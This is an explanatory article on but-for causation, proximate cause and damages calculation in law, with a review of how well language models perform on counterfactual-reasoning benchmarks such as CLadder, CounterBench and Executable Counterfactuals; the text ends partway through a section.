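# How reliably language models reason about but-for causation, proximate cause and damages

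## What a damages claim has to prove

In a damages claim, one party (the claimant, or plaintiff in American courts) asks a court to order another (the defendant) to pay for a loss. Most such claims arise from a broken contract or a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud. To win, the claimant has to prove that the defendant committed a wrong, that the wrong in fact caused harm, that the harm is not too remote from the wrong, and how much money would make up for it. Lawyers and expert witnesses have begun to use language models for parts of this work.

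Suppose an electrician rewires a bakery carelessly. A fault burns out the ovens, and the bakery closes for ten days. Nobody disputes that the wiring was careless, but the owner still has to prove that the bakery would have stayed open had the electrician done the job properly, that a careless electrician is liable for this kind of loss, and how much ten days of trade were worth.

### Factual cause and the but-for world

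A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had some fact been different, such as "The bakery would have opened on Monday if the wiring had been sound." Courts decide factual cause mainly by the but-for test, which uses a counterfactual. The wrong is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and generally not a cause if the harm would have happened anyway. Oxford University Press teaching material on English negligence law illustrates the rule with *Barnett v Kensington & Chelsea Hospital Management Committee*, in which a hospital doctor failed to examine a man who had drunk tea poisoned with arsenic, and the man died. The hospital was at fault, but his widow's claim failed because treatment would have come too late to save him.

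Justice Neil Gorsuch described the but-for test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 case on workplace discrimination: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A harm can have more than one but-for cause. If a collision happened both because the defendant ran a red light and because the plaintiff made a mistake, each is a but-for cause. The test gives the wrong result in cases of overdetermination, where two causes were each enough to produce the harm, so neither was necessary. It gives no result when science cannot yet trace the harm to its source or when nobody knows how the claimant would have behaved.

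The but-for world is an imagined one in which the wrong did not happen and everything independent of it stayed the same. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), in the American federal judiciary's reference manual on scientific evidence, explains that the defendant's proper conduct has to replace the unlawful conduct. The parties often disagree about what that conduct would have been. In one of the guide's hypothetical cases, a copier company has unlawfully tied up its customers with long contracts. A rival calculates its loss by assuming that the customers would have had no contracts at all. The copier company assumes medium-length contracts, which it says would have been lawful, and arrives at a much smaller loss, though both calculations may be arithmetically correct.

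The but-for world also includes later events unrelated to the wrong. In another of the guide's examples, a housepainter's faulty paint starts to peel after a month. Two months later a hurricane strikes that would have ruined even a proper paint job, and the painter argues that the owner should not recover the whole cost of repainting. The but-for world must, however, exclude the effects of the wrong itself. If a rival's unlawful product pushed down the market price, the claimant would otherwise have sold at a higher price, and perhaps sold fewer units as a result. The *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023), from Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, calls defining the counterfactual correctly the main challenge in measuring such harm.

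### Proximate cause

Any event has many but-for causes, most of which don't matter legally. For example, the ovens would have survived if the electrician's parents had never met. Proximate cause is the legal limit on liability for harm that a wrongful act actually caused. Suppose the baker drives to the coast because the shop is closed, and a falling tree crushes the car there. Without the bad wiring, the baker would have been at work, but the electrician does not have to pay for the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law imposes no liability for such coincidences, even when the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's act.

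Courts usually set the limits of proximate cause by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, whether another act intervened, or whether the harm fell within the risk that made the conduct wrongful. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in *Scope of the Risk*, part of an open-access H2O casebook, the US Supreme Court said that the requirement excludes liability where the link between conduct and result is so thin that the result is better described as "mere fortuity". Scholars disagree about whether proximate cause is a question of fact or policy. Allen and colleagues point out that reasonable foreseeability is not a term of art in economics, and that a damages expert may have to take it as an assumption from the lawyers. A person or program could therefore describe the but-for world perfectly and still not know who is liable for which losses.

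### The measure of loss

For a business, the loss is the profit it would have made in the but-for world minus the profit it actually made:

loss = but-for profits − actual profits

Profit is revenue minus costs, so lost profit also equals lost revenue minus the costs that the claimant avoided because of the wrong. Suppose the bakery would have sold $30,000 of bread in the ten days and spent $18,000 on flour, wages, rent and insurance. Its but-for profit is $12,000. In fact it sold nothing and still owed $4,000 in rent and insurance, so its actual profit is −$4,000. The loss is $12,000 − (−$4,000) = $16,000. A claim for the full $30,000 would leave out the $14,000 that the closure saved in flour and wages, while a claim for $12,000 would leave out the $4,000 still owed in rent and insurance. The California jury instruction in Justia's *Loss of Profits*, for contract cases where the claimant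 made some profit despite the breach, has jurors start with the revenue the claimant would have received, subtract the costs it would have had, and then turn to the actual figures.

The formula leaves the choice of but-for world open. Allen and colleagues describe an agent who spends $1,000 listing a farm for sale at $1 million, for a fee of 6%. A buyer offers the full price, and the owner withdraws the listing. If the owner kept the bargain in the but-for world, the agent has lost a $60,000 fee. If the two never made a bargain in that world, the agent has lost $1,000. Lawyers call the larger figure expectation damages and the smaller one reliance damages, and which applies is a legal question. Adding the two is a mistake. A business's set-up costs, for example, occur both in the actual world and in a but-for world where the other side performed, so they cancel out.

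Other rules can raise or lower the award. A claimant cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided, so a baker who turned down free use of a neighbour's kitchen may get less. Interest may be due for the time between the loss and the judgment. The figure must also cover only losses caused by the wrong that the claimant has proved. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013) the US Supreme Court rejected an expert's model because it did not isolate the damage due to the one theory of wrongdoing still in the case.

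Non-pecuniary damages compensate for harm that has no price to put into a formula, such as pain, distress and humiliation. American lawyers often call them noneconomic damages. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025) has jurors state economic and noneconomic damages separately. Its *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025) tells jurors that "no fixed standard exists" for the noneconomic part and that they must use their judgment to reach a reasonable amount. The notes to that instruction quote a California appeal court's remark that there is no market price for a scar. Judges who make awards without a jury also have some discretion. Under the practice direction on compensation in the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court*, judges consider the nature and effects of the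 violation, the court's own practice in similar cases and economic conditions in the country concerned. They may also decide that a finding in the applicant's favour is sufficient without any money.

### How sure a court has to be

Civil courts in the United States and England ordinarily ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, whereas criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Burden of proof; greater weight of the evidence; clear and convincing evidence* (2025) gives a jury instruction with this civil standard and adds that evenly balanced evidence is not sufficient. The committee's commentary says that evidence only slightly stronger than the opposing evidence is enough, though New Mexico requires stronger proof for some allegations, including fraud. If the evidence makes it 51% likely that sound wiring would have saved the ovens, the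 baker has proved factual cause and can recover in full, but at 50% the baker recovers nothing.

The standard for proving the amount of damages is looser than the standard for proving that harm occurred. American courts generally require "reasonable certainty", which excludes speculation but does not demand mathematical precision. Spanish law goes further for breaches of competition law. Once a claimant has proved some harm, a court may estimate the amount if exact proof is practically impossible or excessively difficult, according to the CNMC.

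Courts and economists can reach different figures from the same evidence. Allen and colleagues imagine a company that loses the chance to launch a drug. The company would have earned $2 billion if regulators approved the drug and lost $1 billion if they didn't. If the chance of approval was 90%, a court may treat approval as certain and award $2 billion. An economist would weight each outcome by its probability and get $1.7 billion (0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion). If the chance was 40%, a court may award nothing because the loss is too speculative, while an economist would get $200 million (0.4 × $2 billion − 0.6 × $1 billion).

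### What "reliable" means for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and writes new text piece by piece, basing each piece on what came before. The prompt is the text a user gives it, including the question and any documents. Models usually choose each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In step-by-step answering, or chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before giving a conclusion. This often helps with problems that have several stages, though the written steps may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with agreed answers or marking rules, that researchers can use to compare models.

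An answer about causation or damages can be reliable in three senses. First, it can be correct, where a right answer exists. On the figures above, the bakery lost $16,000. Second, it can be stable. A model that gives $16,000 on Monday and $23,000 on Tuesday for an identical prompt is of little use to a court, even if its answers are accurate on average. Third, it can depend on the relevant facts and not on how they are presented. The answer should be the same whether the facts come from the baker's lawyer or the electrician's insurer, and whether or not somebody mentions an unrelated sum of money first. But if it emerges that health inspectors had already ordered the bakery to close for those same ten days, the loss of trade from the wiring should fall to zero.

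A model can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a model that answered $16,000 to every question about bakeries would be perfectly stable and immune to framing, but useless. No single figure is right for pain and distress, so a researcher can't check whether a model's answer is strictly correct. The researcher can still check whether the figure stays steady when the question is repeated, whether irrelevant details change it, and whether a worse injury brings a larger sum.

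### Testing answers about a world nobody saw

It is hard to test whether a model's answer is correct because nobody observes the but-for world. If a bakery closed for ten days, for example, no record shows what it would have earned had it stayed open. A medical researcher can estimate a drug's average effect by comparing a treated group with an untreated one, but a damages claim is about one claimant. Researchers have therefore had to find substitutes for the missing observation to grade models' answers.

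One kind of test uses an invented world with known rules. The researcher sets what depends on what (the ovens run only if the wiring is sound and the gas is on), so the counterfactual answer can be calculated exactly. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a philosophers' version, small diagrams in which events trigger or block other events. Researchers can change a single fact to see its effect, and they can write new cases that were not in any model's training data. A good score shows that a model can follow causal rules it is given, but not that it could work out the rules from invoices, emails and conflicting witnesses, which is most of the work in a real claim. Even complete rules can leave room for argument about what counts as a cause. Each neuron diagram fixes what happens in it, but the paper still has to propose its own definition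 of "cause" to cover all its examples.

Some tests compare a model's answers with the outcomes of real court cases. *LexChain* (2025) draws on Chinese tort judgments and checks whether a model can identify the elements of liability (conduct, harm, causation and fault), each defendant's share and the compensation due. A model that does well on such a test can reproduce what courts decide, which is useful for advising on settlements. But the judges could not observe the but-for world either. Where the claimant bears the burden of proof, a finding of "no causation" may mean only that the evidence was evenly balanced. In the drug company's case, a model that did the economics properly and answered $1.7 billion would lose marks if the court's figure was $2 billion. The test may also give the answer away, because judges already know the result when they write up the facts, and the model may have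 been trained on the published judgments. Outcomes are a better guide for non-pecuniary awards at a court like the European Court of Human Rights, where judges are supposed to consider practice in similar cases.

The remaining option is an expert marking scheme, in which specialists list the points a good answer should contain and people or other models mark against the list. Markers can then credit sound reasoning that ends in a debatable figure, and catch bad reasoning behind a correct one. But a scheme is only as authoritative as the specialists who wrote it, and competent specialists disagree. The two sides' experts in the copier dispute would write different schemes because their lawyers gave them different legal assumptions, so a fair scheme has to state which assumptions apply. Markers also see only the written reasoning, and a model may have reached its figure some other way.

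## Working out a counterfactual when the causes are known

Suppose a company sells food from five vans, and a garage wrongfully keeps two of them for a week. Weekly sales, in thousands of dollars, follow a known rule:

sales = 20 × vans + local demand

Local demand covers everything else that affects sales, such as the weather and public holidays. It averages 25 but varies from week to week, and nobody records it. The company sold 75 that week with three vans. How much would it have sold with five?

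The rule is a very small structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. Most tests of counterfactual reasoning give the language model such rules and do not address how to estimate them from business records.

### Three levels and three steps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies most of these tests, divides causal questions into three levels, which *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes as observing, acting and imagining. An answer at one level does not in general settle a question at a higher one, as the example of the vans shows.

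- **Association.** How much does the company sell in weeks when five vans are out? The sales records answer this, but they may mislead anyone who wants to know what vans contribute. If the company sends out all five mainly in busy weeks, when demand averages 35, the records will show average sales of 135.
- **Intervention.** How much will the company sell, on average, if it sends out five vans regardless of demand? The answer is 20 × 5 + 25 = 125.
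- **Counterfactual.** How much would the company have sold in that particular week with five vans, given that it sold 75 with three?

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. The first uses P(y | x), the chance of outcome y when we see x. The second uses P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when we bring x about. The third uses P(yₓ | x′, y′), the chance that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. The but-for test belongs to the third level because it concerns one claimant and a past event whose outcome we know.

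Answering a counterfactual takes three steps. The first, called abduction, is to infer the background factors from what happened. Three vans account for 60 of the 75 in sales, so demand that week was only 15. The second is to change only the fact in question, so there are now five vans and demand is still 15. The third is to recompute sales, which gives 20 × 5 + 15 = 115. The company lost 115 − 75 = 40, or $40,000.

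A language model that skips the first step and uses the average demand of 25 will get sales of 125 and a loss of 50. The mistake is easy to overlook because 125 is the correct answer to the intervention question. Here the mistake overcompensates the company by $10,000 because the week was slack. In a busy week with a demand of 35, the company would have sold 95 with three vans, and the same mistake would give a loss of only 30.

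A quicker way to get 40 is to multiply the two missing vans by 20. This works because demand adds the same amount however many vans are out. But if each van took 30 in a busy week and 10 in a slack one, the missing vans would be worth 60 or 20, and we would have to look at what the other three sold to know which.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, long the best-known test of formal causal reasoning in language models. It is a program that generates yes-or-no questions from structural causal models. Each question includes a short story about what causes what, usually with some probabilities. The questions cover ten types of causal problem across Pearl's three levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every question supplies all the information needed, so a model never has to judge whether the evidence supports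 a causal conclusion.

The first scores were poor. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that in Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% overall and GPT-4 scored 62.0%, where guessing would score about 50%. Jin and colleagues also tried a prompt called CausalCoT, which has the model write out the causal graph, classify the question and collect the relevant data before calculating. It raised GPT-4's score on association questions from 63.0% to 83.4%, but on intervention questions only from 62.8% to 67.5%.

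Those results are now out of date. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the CLadder program to write 9,866 new questions and tested models released up to 2026 on them. The last column of the table below covers the question type closest to the but-for test. These questions ask what would have happened had one fact been different, under rules that involve no chance. "With reasoning" means the model works through the problem at length before answering, here at a medium setting.

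| System tested by Clarke and colleagues | All questions | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Random forest (not a language model) | 86.8% | 48.6% |

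Three years of new models raised scores on the fixed-rule counterfactuals by only about five points, from 67.1% to 72.2%, when the models answered immediately. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason first added another 21 points.

Clarke and colleagues don't believe that the high scores show causal reasoning. They think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned patterns that predict the answers. For example, a model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The random forest in the table, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, got 86.8% of the questions right using only features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain phrases.

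The researchers also removed text that a causal reasoner would need. Deleting the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Ordinary knowledge, rather than memory of the test, may explain part of this, since many of the stories have effects in the direction a reader would expect. Other results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it almost always got it wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right 8% of the time.

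The case against the scores is weaker for fixed-rule counterfactuals, the questions that matter most here. The random forest did no better than chance on them, so its shortcuts can't explain a score of 94%. Memorised patterns should also help a model that answers immediately, yet GPT-5.5 got only 70.1% that way. Subtler patterns may still exist. Clarke and colleagues trained four small open models on 16,000 public CLadder examples, and all four then scored above 94% overall, which would be hard to do while guessing on any large group of questions.

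Clarke and colleagues also tried the models on a second test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactuals about invented things with names like "Ziklo", so general knowledge doesn't help. In a typical question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and the model must say whether Y would occur without X. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52%, with or without reasoning. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over.

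That conclusion may be too strong. Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that called for a one-word answer, and the prompt makes a large difference on this test. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4o rose from 52.8% with an ordinary prompt to 75.8% with CausalCoT. GPT-4o mini got exactly 50% on four of the five question types by giving the same answer every time, so a score of 50% need not mean random guessing. A model might give the same answer every time if it reads the rules differently from the people who wrote them. "X causes V1" does not rule out other causes of V1, and if there are any, the rules do not determine whether Y would occur without X.

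### Tests with a hidden factor

CounterBench has another weakness as a test of counterfactuals. If a question states every relevant fact, the model has nothing to infer from what happened. It can change one fact and follow the rules forward, as it would for an intervention. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many earlier tests skipped this inference, the first of the three steps, and so overestimated the models' ability.

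Their own test leaves out a number that the model has to work out. One set of questions consists of word problems much like the van example. In one, somebody orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. The bill comes to $353.88, and the model must say what eleven trays would have cost. The discounted trays come to 6 × $68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the fees were $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × $68 × 0.86 + 11 × $0.50 = $648.78. Each problem also has a second version, identical except that it states the missing number, so a model can go straight to the last calculation.

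The models did worse when they had to find the fee themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 79.7% to 73.1%. A firm relying on GPT-4o for such sums in 2024 would have got nearly a third of them wrong, even though the model could nearly always do the calculation when given the fee.

The other questions use short computer programs. The model is given the program, one input and the output it produced, but not a second number that also affected the output. It must predict the output for a different input, with the hidden number unchanged. Sometimes several values of the hidden number fit the original result, and the strictest score requires the model to list every possible answer and no wrong ones. On that score, o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, got between 74% and 90% on three kinds of program but 42.3% on programs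 with three hidden numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 47% and 61%. GPT-4o scored 4.4% on programs with "while" loops, which repeat a calculation until a condition fails. Most models without built-in reasoning scored below 10% on those programs, though they could score over 70% when given the hidden number.

Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' written working and found that they most often went wrong at the first step, inferring the hidden number. Some tried one value after another. Others split the problem into more and more cases and kept going back over the same steps. Others treated the problem as too complicated and simply assumed a value, such as 3. This last error is the most worrying for a damages claim, because the rest of the calculation can be correct. It is how a model would arrive at a loss of 50 for the van company.

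All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The CLadder results suggest that newer reasoning models are much better at yes-or-no counterfactuals. But those don't require a model to work back to an exact figure, so scores on them aren't interchangeable with scores on questions that do.

### Causal reasoning, reading or arithmetic

A wrong answer to the van question could have several causes. A model that answers 125, but gets 115 when told that demand was 15, has failed to infer demand. One that writes "100 + 15 = 105" has made an arithmetic mistake. One that treats 75 as the sales of the two missing vans has misread the question. Only the first is a failure of causal reasoning, and it needs a different remedy from the other two.

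The paired questions in *Executable Counterfactuals* come close to this diagnosis. Both versions of a question use the same story and the same final calculation, but one reveals the hidden number. A model that answers that version correctly can evidently read the problem and work forwards. But the harder version also requires more arithmetic, since finding the catering fee takes an extra subtraction and division, so some of the gap between the two scores must come from errors in those steps.

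Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written working twice, once for its plan and once for the accuracy of its calculations. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not plan better. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got higher marks for planning than the version with 32 billion on three of the four kinds of program. This supports the view that the models' weakness is in knowing what to work out. However, the marking scheme somewhat exaggerates this weakness because it penalizes trying every possible hidden number in turn, which is slow but valid if the model finishes.

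Chen and colleagues classified the errors that models from 2024 made on CounterBench with the CausalCoT prompt. In 86% of cases, the model extracted the rules and facts correctly but made a mistake in applying them. Few errors came from misreading the causal story or from giving a final answer that contradicted a correct result. None came from arithmetic, because CounterBench doesn't contain any.

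Small models still make arithmetic mistakes. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.2 3B concluded that 55 was at least as large as 63. GPT-5.2's trouble with "hard-working" shows that irrelevant wording can mislead even a much larger model. The evidence therefore points to more than one cause. When a problem had an unobserved background, inferring it was the main difficulty for the models of 2024 and 2025. Their calculation errors also grew with the length of the problem.

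### When the right answer contradicts common sense

Claims for damages sometimes depend on surprising facts. A shop may have sold more after a competitor opened next door, because the competitor drew people to the street. A model that relies on what usually happens would get the but-for world wrong even if it were given the evidence.

CLadder includes stories whose stated causes contradict common sense. Clarke and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2% on these and 94.2% on the easy set. Jin and colleagues had likewise found that replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words made almost no difference. A strange story wouldn't affect a model that answers only by comparing two percentages, so these results don't show that models follow the stated facts over common sense.

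*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) instead used 40 real policy cases from published research in economics and social science, some with obvious results and some with surprising ones. In one famous case, day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. The study tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the cases, with five different prompts and ten repetitions of each.

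In the harder format, the model had to say whether the policy caused an increase, a decrease or no significant change. Accuracy was about the same for obvious cases (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%). When He asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. He's explanation is that the first step often starts from the intuitive answer, and later steps only partly correct it.

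The models differed more than the averages suggest. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% on the counter-intuitive cases in the harder format, while GPT-4.1 got 43.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. So not all recent models have this weakness. However, that format had only eight counter-intuitive cases, and one of the two that models most often got wrong concerns the effect of gun-carrying laws on violent crime, which researchers still dispute. The studies used were also prominent enough to be in the models' training data. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can recall a surprising finding, whereas the surprising facts in a claimant's case would normally be new to it.

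A model may also go wrong by answering by analogy with a question it has seen before. For *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same events that sound alike but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon causes both (yes). They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. After training on the answers alone, it scored 52.4% on questions with a common cause like the monsoon, about the same as before training. When the training examples also included the causal reasoning behind each answer, it scored 89.2%. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, but they do show that correct answers alone may not teach a model to distinguish similar cases.

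### What prompts, code, training and checks add

The easiest improvement is to have the model work through the problem before it answers, as the CLadder results show. More specific instructions can help further. Chen and colleagues' CoIn prompt takes a model through the three steps and has it go back and check its conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89.9% on CounterBench with CoIn, compared with 71.0% with CausalCoT. A prompt that merely flatters the model may lower accuracy. In He's experiment, telling the models that they were experienced econometricians cut overall accuracy from 80.8% to 68.6%, mainly because they more often answered that the policy had no significant effect.

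Writing and running code should remove most arithmetic errors. A program can also quickly try thousands of hidden values, which would make the models' habit of trying one after another a sensible method. Despite its title, *Executable Counterfactuals* doesn't measure the benefit of running code, because its prompts required the models to reason about each program without running it. Code would not fix every error, since a program in which the model has wrongly set demand to 25 will still return the wrong loss.

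Vashishtha and colleagues measured how much training helps. They first trained small Qwen models to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. On programs like those in the training set, the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 13.9% to 59.0% by the strictest score. On programs with loops, which were not in the training set, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. They then tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer. This raised the score to 67.8% on familiar programs and 8.1% on loops. It also improved results on the word problems, though the training had used only code. The models had apparently learned something general about working backwards, but 8.1% is still very low, and the researchers attribute many of the remaining errors to faulty calculation.

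Lin and colleagues propose double counterfactual consistency, a check that requires no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one fact and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. If they don't, the user discards the attempt and has the model try again. In their experiments, this took about four attempts on average. They tested six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The check improved most models' results on school mathematics problems with an added "what if" condition. On altered programming problems it helped the Llama models and hurt the others, and on ordinary school mathematics it made little difference.

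Lin and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that assumes an average demand of 25 will predict sales of 85 with three vans, 125 with five, and 85 again with three. It passes the consistency check, although the company actually sold 75. For a damages claim, a better test is whether the model's method reproduces the actual sales figure, which is already in evidence. That test exposes the mistake immediately.

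Repeating the question and taking the most common answer has the same limitation. When He did this with ten answers to each question, accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to make the same mistake every time.

### Open-ended questions

Few real disputes come with a complete set of rules. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. These questions have no correct answer to calculate, so another model, GPT-5.4, graded the explanations. Half of the score measures how many of the causal links in an answer the text supports, and the other half comes from a marking scheme written for each question.

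GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.3. The other three scored between 52 and 55. The grader was told to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and an answer could lose marks merely for leaving something out, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it was wrong a third of the time. The ranking is more trustworthy than the marks. It stayed the same when the researchers used a model from a different company as the grader, and the scores correlated well with those of human judges.

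The weaker answers had faults that are familiar from legal argument. The most common was a missing link between a cause and its supposed effect, which affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. In 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the others', the reasoning also drifted from the premise back to the real world. The equivalent in a damages claim would be to assume that the company had its vans but still lost the customers who left because the vans were missing.

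The answer about combat pilots got its lowest mark because it didn't explain what earlier change would have made the policy possible. Damages experts face a similar question when they must decide what the defendant would lawfully have done instead, as in the dispute over copier contracts. Special prompts raised GPT-5.5's score only a little, by 2.6 points with CausalCoT and 1.3 with CoIn. Older models gained far more from such prompts on CounterBench, where the rules were given.

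Models may also avoid giving a definite answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test in which models labelled 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on further facts. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. A careful expert may also say that the answer depends on facts nobody has established, but a civil court still has to decide the case and needs to know how likely it is that the harm would have happened anyway.

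## The probability that the harm would not have happened otherwise

The van company's loss could be calculated exactly because its sales followed a known rule, but most claimants have no such rule. Suppose an employer carelessly exposes 1,000 workers to a solvent, and 30 of them develop a kidney disease. Among 1,000 similar workers who never handled the solvent, 10 develop the disease. One of the 30 sues. No medical test can show whether this worker would have fallen ill without the exposure, so the but-for test becomes a question of probability.

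### Necessity, sufficiency and the doubled risk

The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm which followed a wrong would not have occurred without it. The probability of sufficiency starts from people who escaped both the wrong and the harm, and is the chance that the wrong would have harmed them. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, illustrate the two with smoking. Necessity concerns a smoker with cancer, who asks how likely it is that not smoking would have prevented it. Sufficiency concerns a healthy non-smoker, who asks how likely cancer would have been with smoking. In symbols, where x and y mean that the cause and the harm occurred and x′ and y′ mean that they did not:

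probability of necessity = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

probability of sufficiency = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

The but-for test concerns only necessity. Under two assumptions, we can calculate it from the rate of harm with exposure (p₁) and without it (p₀):

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The first assumption is no confounding, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups do not differ in other ways that affect the disease. The exposed workers would then have had 10 cases without the solvent. The second assumption is that the solvent never prevents the disease, so the 10 workers who would have fallen ill anyway must be among the 30 who did. The other 20 would not have fallen ill without it, so the probability of necessity is 20/30, or 0.67.

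The probability of sufficiency is much lower, at about 2%, because the solvent would have made 20 of the 990 healthy unexposed workers ill. A defendant who truthfully says that the solvent leaves nearly everyone unharmed has not answered the claim.

A doubled risk matters because, under the formula, the probability of necessity exceeds one half only when p₁ is more than twice p₀. If the solvent had exactly doubled the risk, from 10 cases to 20, half of the sick workers would have been ill anyway. The evidence would be evenly balanced, so a claimant with no other evidence would lose. If cases had risen only from 10 to 15, the probability would be 0.33.

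### When the assumptions fail

Confounding can raise or lower the probability of necessity. If the exposed workers were older, they might have had 20 cases even without the solvent. The probability would then be (30 − 20)/30 = 0.33, and the claimant should lose. If they were unusually fit and would have had only 5 cases, the probability would be 0.83. The recorded rates are 30 and 10 in both situations, so a model given only those rates has no basis for choosing between them.

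If the solvent prevents some cases of the disease, the formula gives a minimum. Suppose it protected all 10 workers who would otherwise have fallen ill, and made 30 others ill. The rates would still be 30 and 10, but the solvent would have caused all 30 cases. With no confounding, Watson and Beckers's bounds therefore run from 0.67 to 1. For 15 cases against 10, they run from 0.33 to 1. So if the risk has more than doubled, the probability is above 0.5 and the claimant meets the standard of proof. A smaller increase leaves the claim unproved but does not show that the solvent was harmless to this worker.

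Analysts can also allow for limited confounding. Watson and Beckers calculate ranges for the probability when hidden factors change a person's chance of exposure by no more than a stated amount. An expert could use these ranges to show how much confounding would bring the probability below one half.

The probability of necessity also depends on what a model assumes about chance. The usual models assume that background factors, even if nobody can observe them, settle whether each worker would have fallen ill without the solvent. Watson and Beckers study models in which some chance remains after every cause is fixed. If there were no hidden factors and workers fell ill purely by chance at the given rates, a sick worker would have had a 99% chance of staying healthy without the solvent, so the probability of necessity would be 0.99. It would be the same if the solvent had raised the risk only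 from 10 cases to 11. A court that reasoned this way would find for almost anyone who was exposed and caught a rare disease, so the doubled-risk rule depends on the usual assumption about background factors.

A good answer from a language model would therefore state its assumptions or give a range. In a side experiment, *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) gave Claude (version not named) the results of an imaginary trial in which the outcome occurred in 70% of treated people and 50% of untreated people. The probability of necessity is 0.286 if the treatment never prevents the outcome and 0.50 if the outcomes with and without treatment are independent. Claude answered 0.40 all five times. That figure is possible, but the data don't favor it over other possible values. It equals the probability of sufficiency when treatment never prevents the outcome (0.2/0.5), so Claude may have confused sufficiency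 with necessity. On 300 randomly generated problems, 28% of a frontier model's answers fell outside the range that the data allowed.

### Calculating the probability from a model's answers

Most researchers in this area ask the model many yes-or-no questions, some about what happened and some about what would have happened otherwise. They then calculate the probability that its answers imply, instead of asking the model for one.

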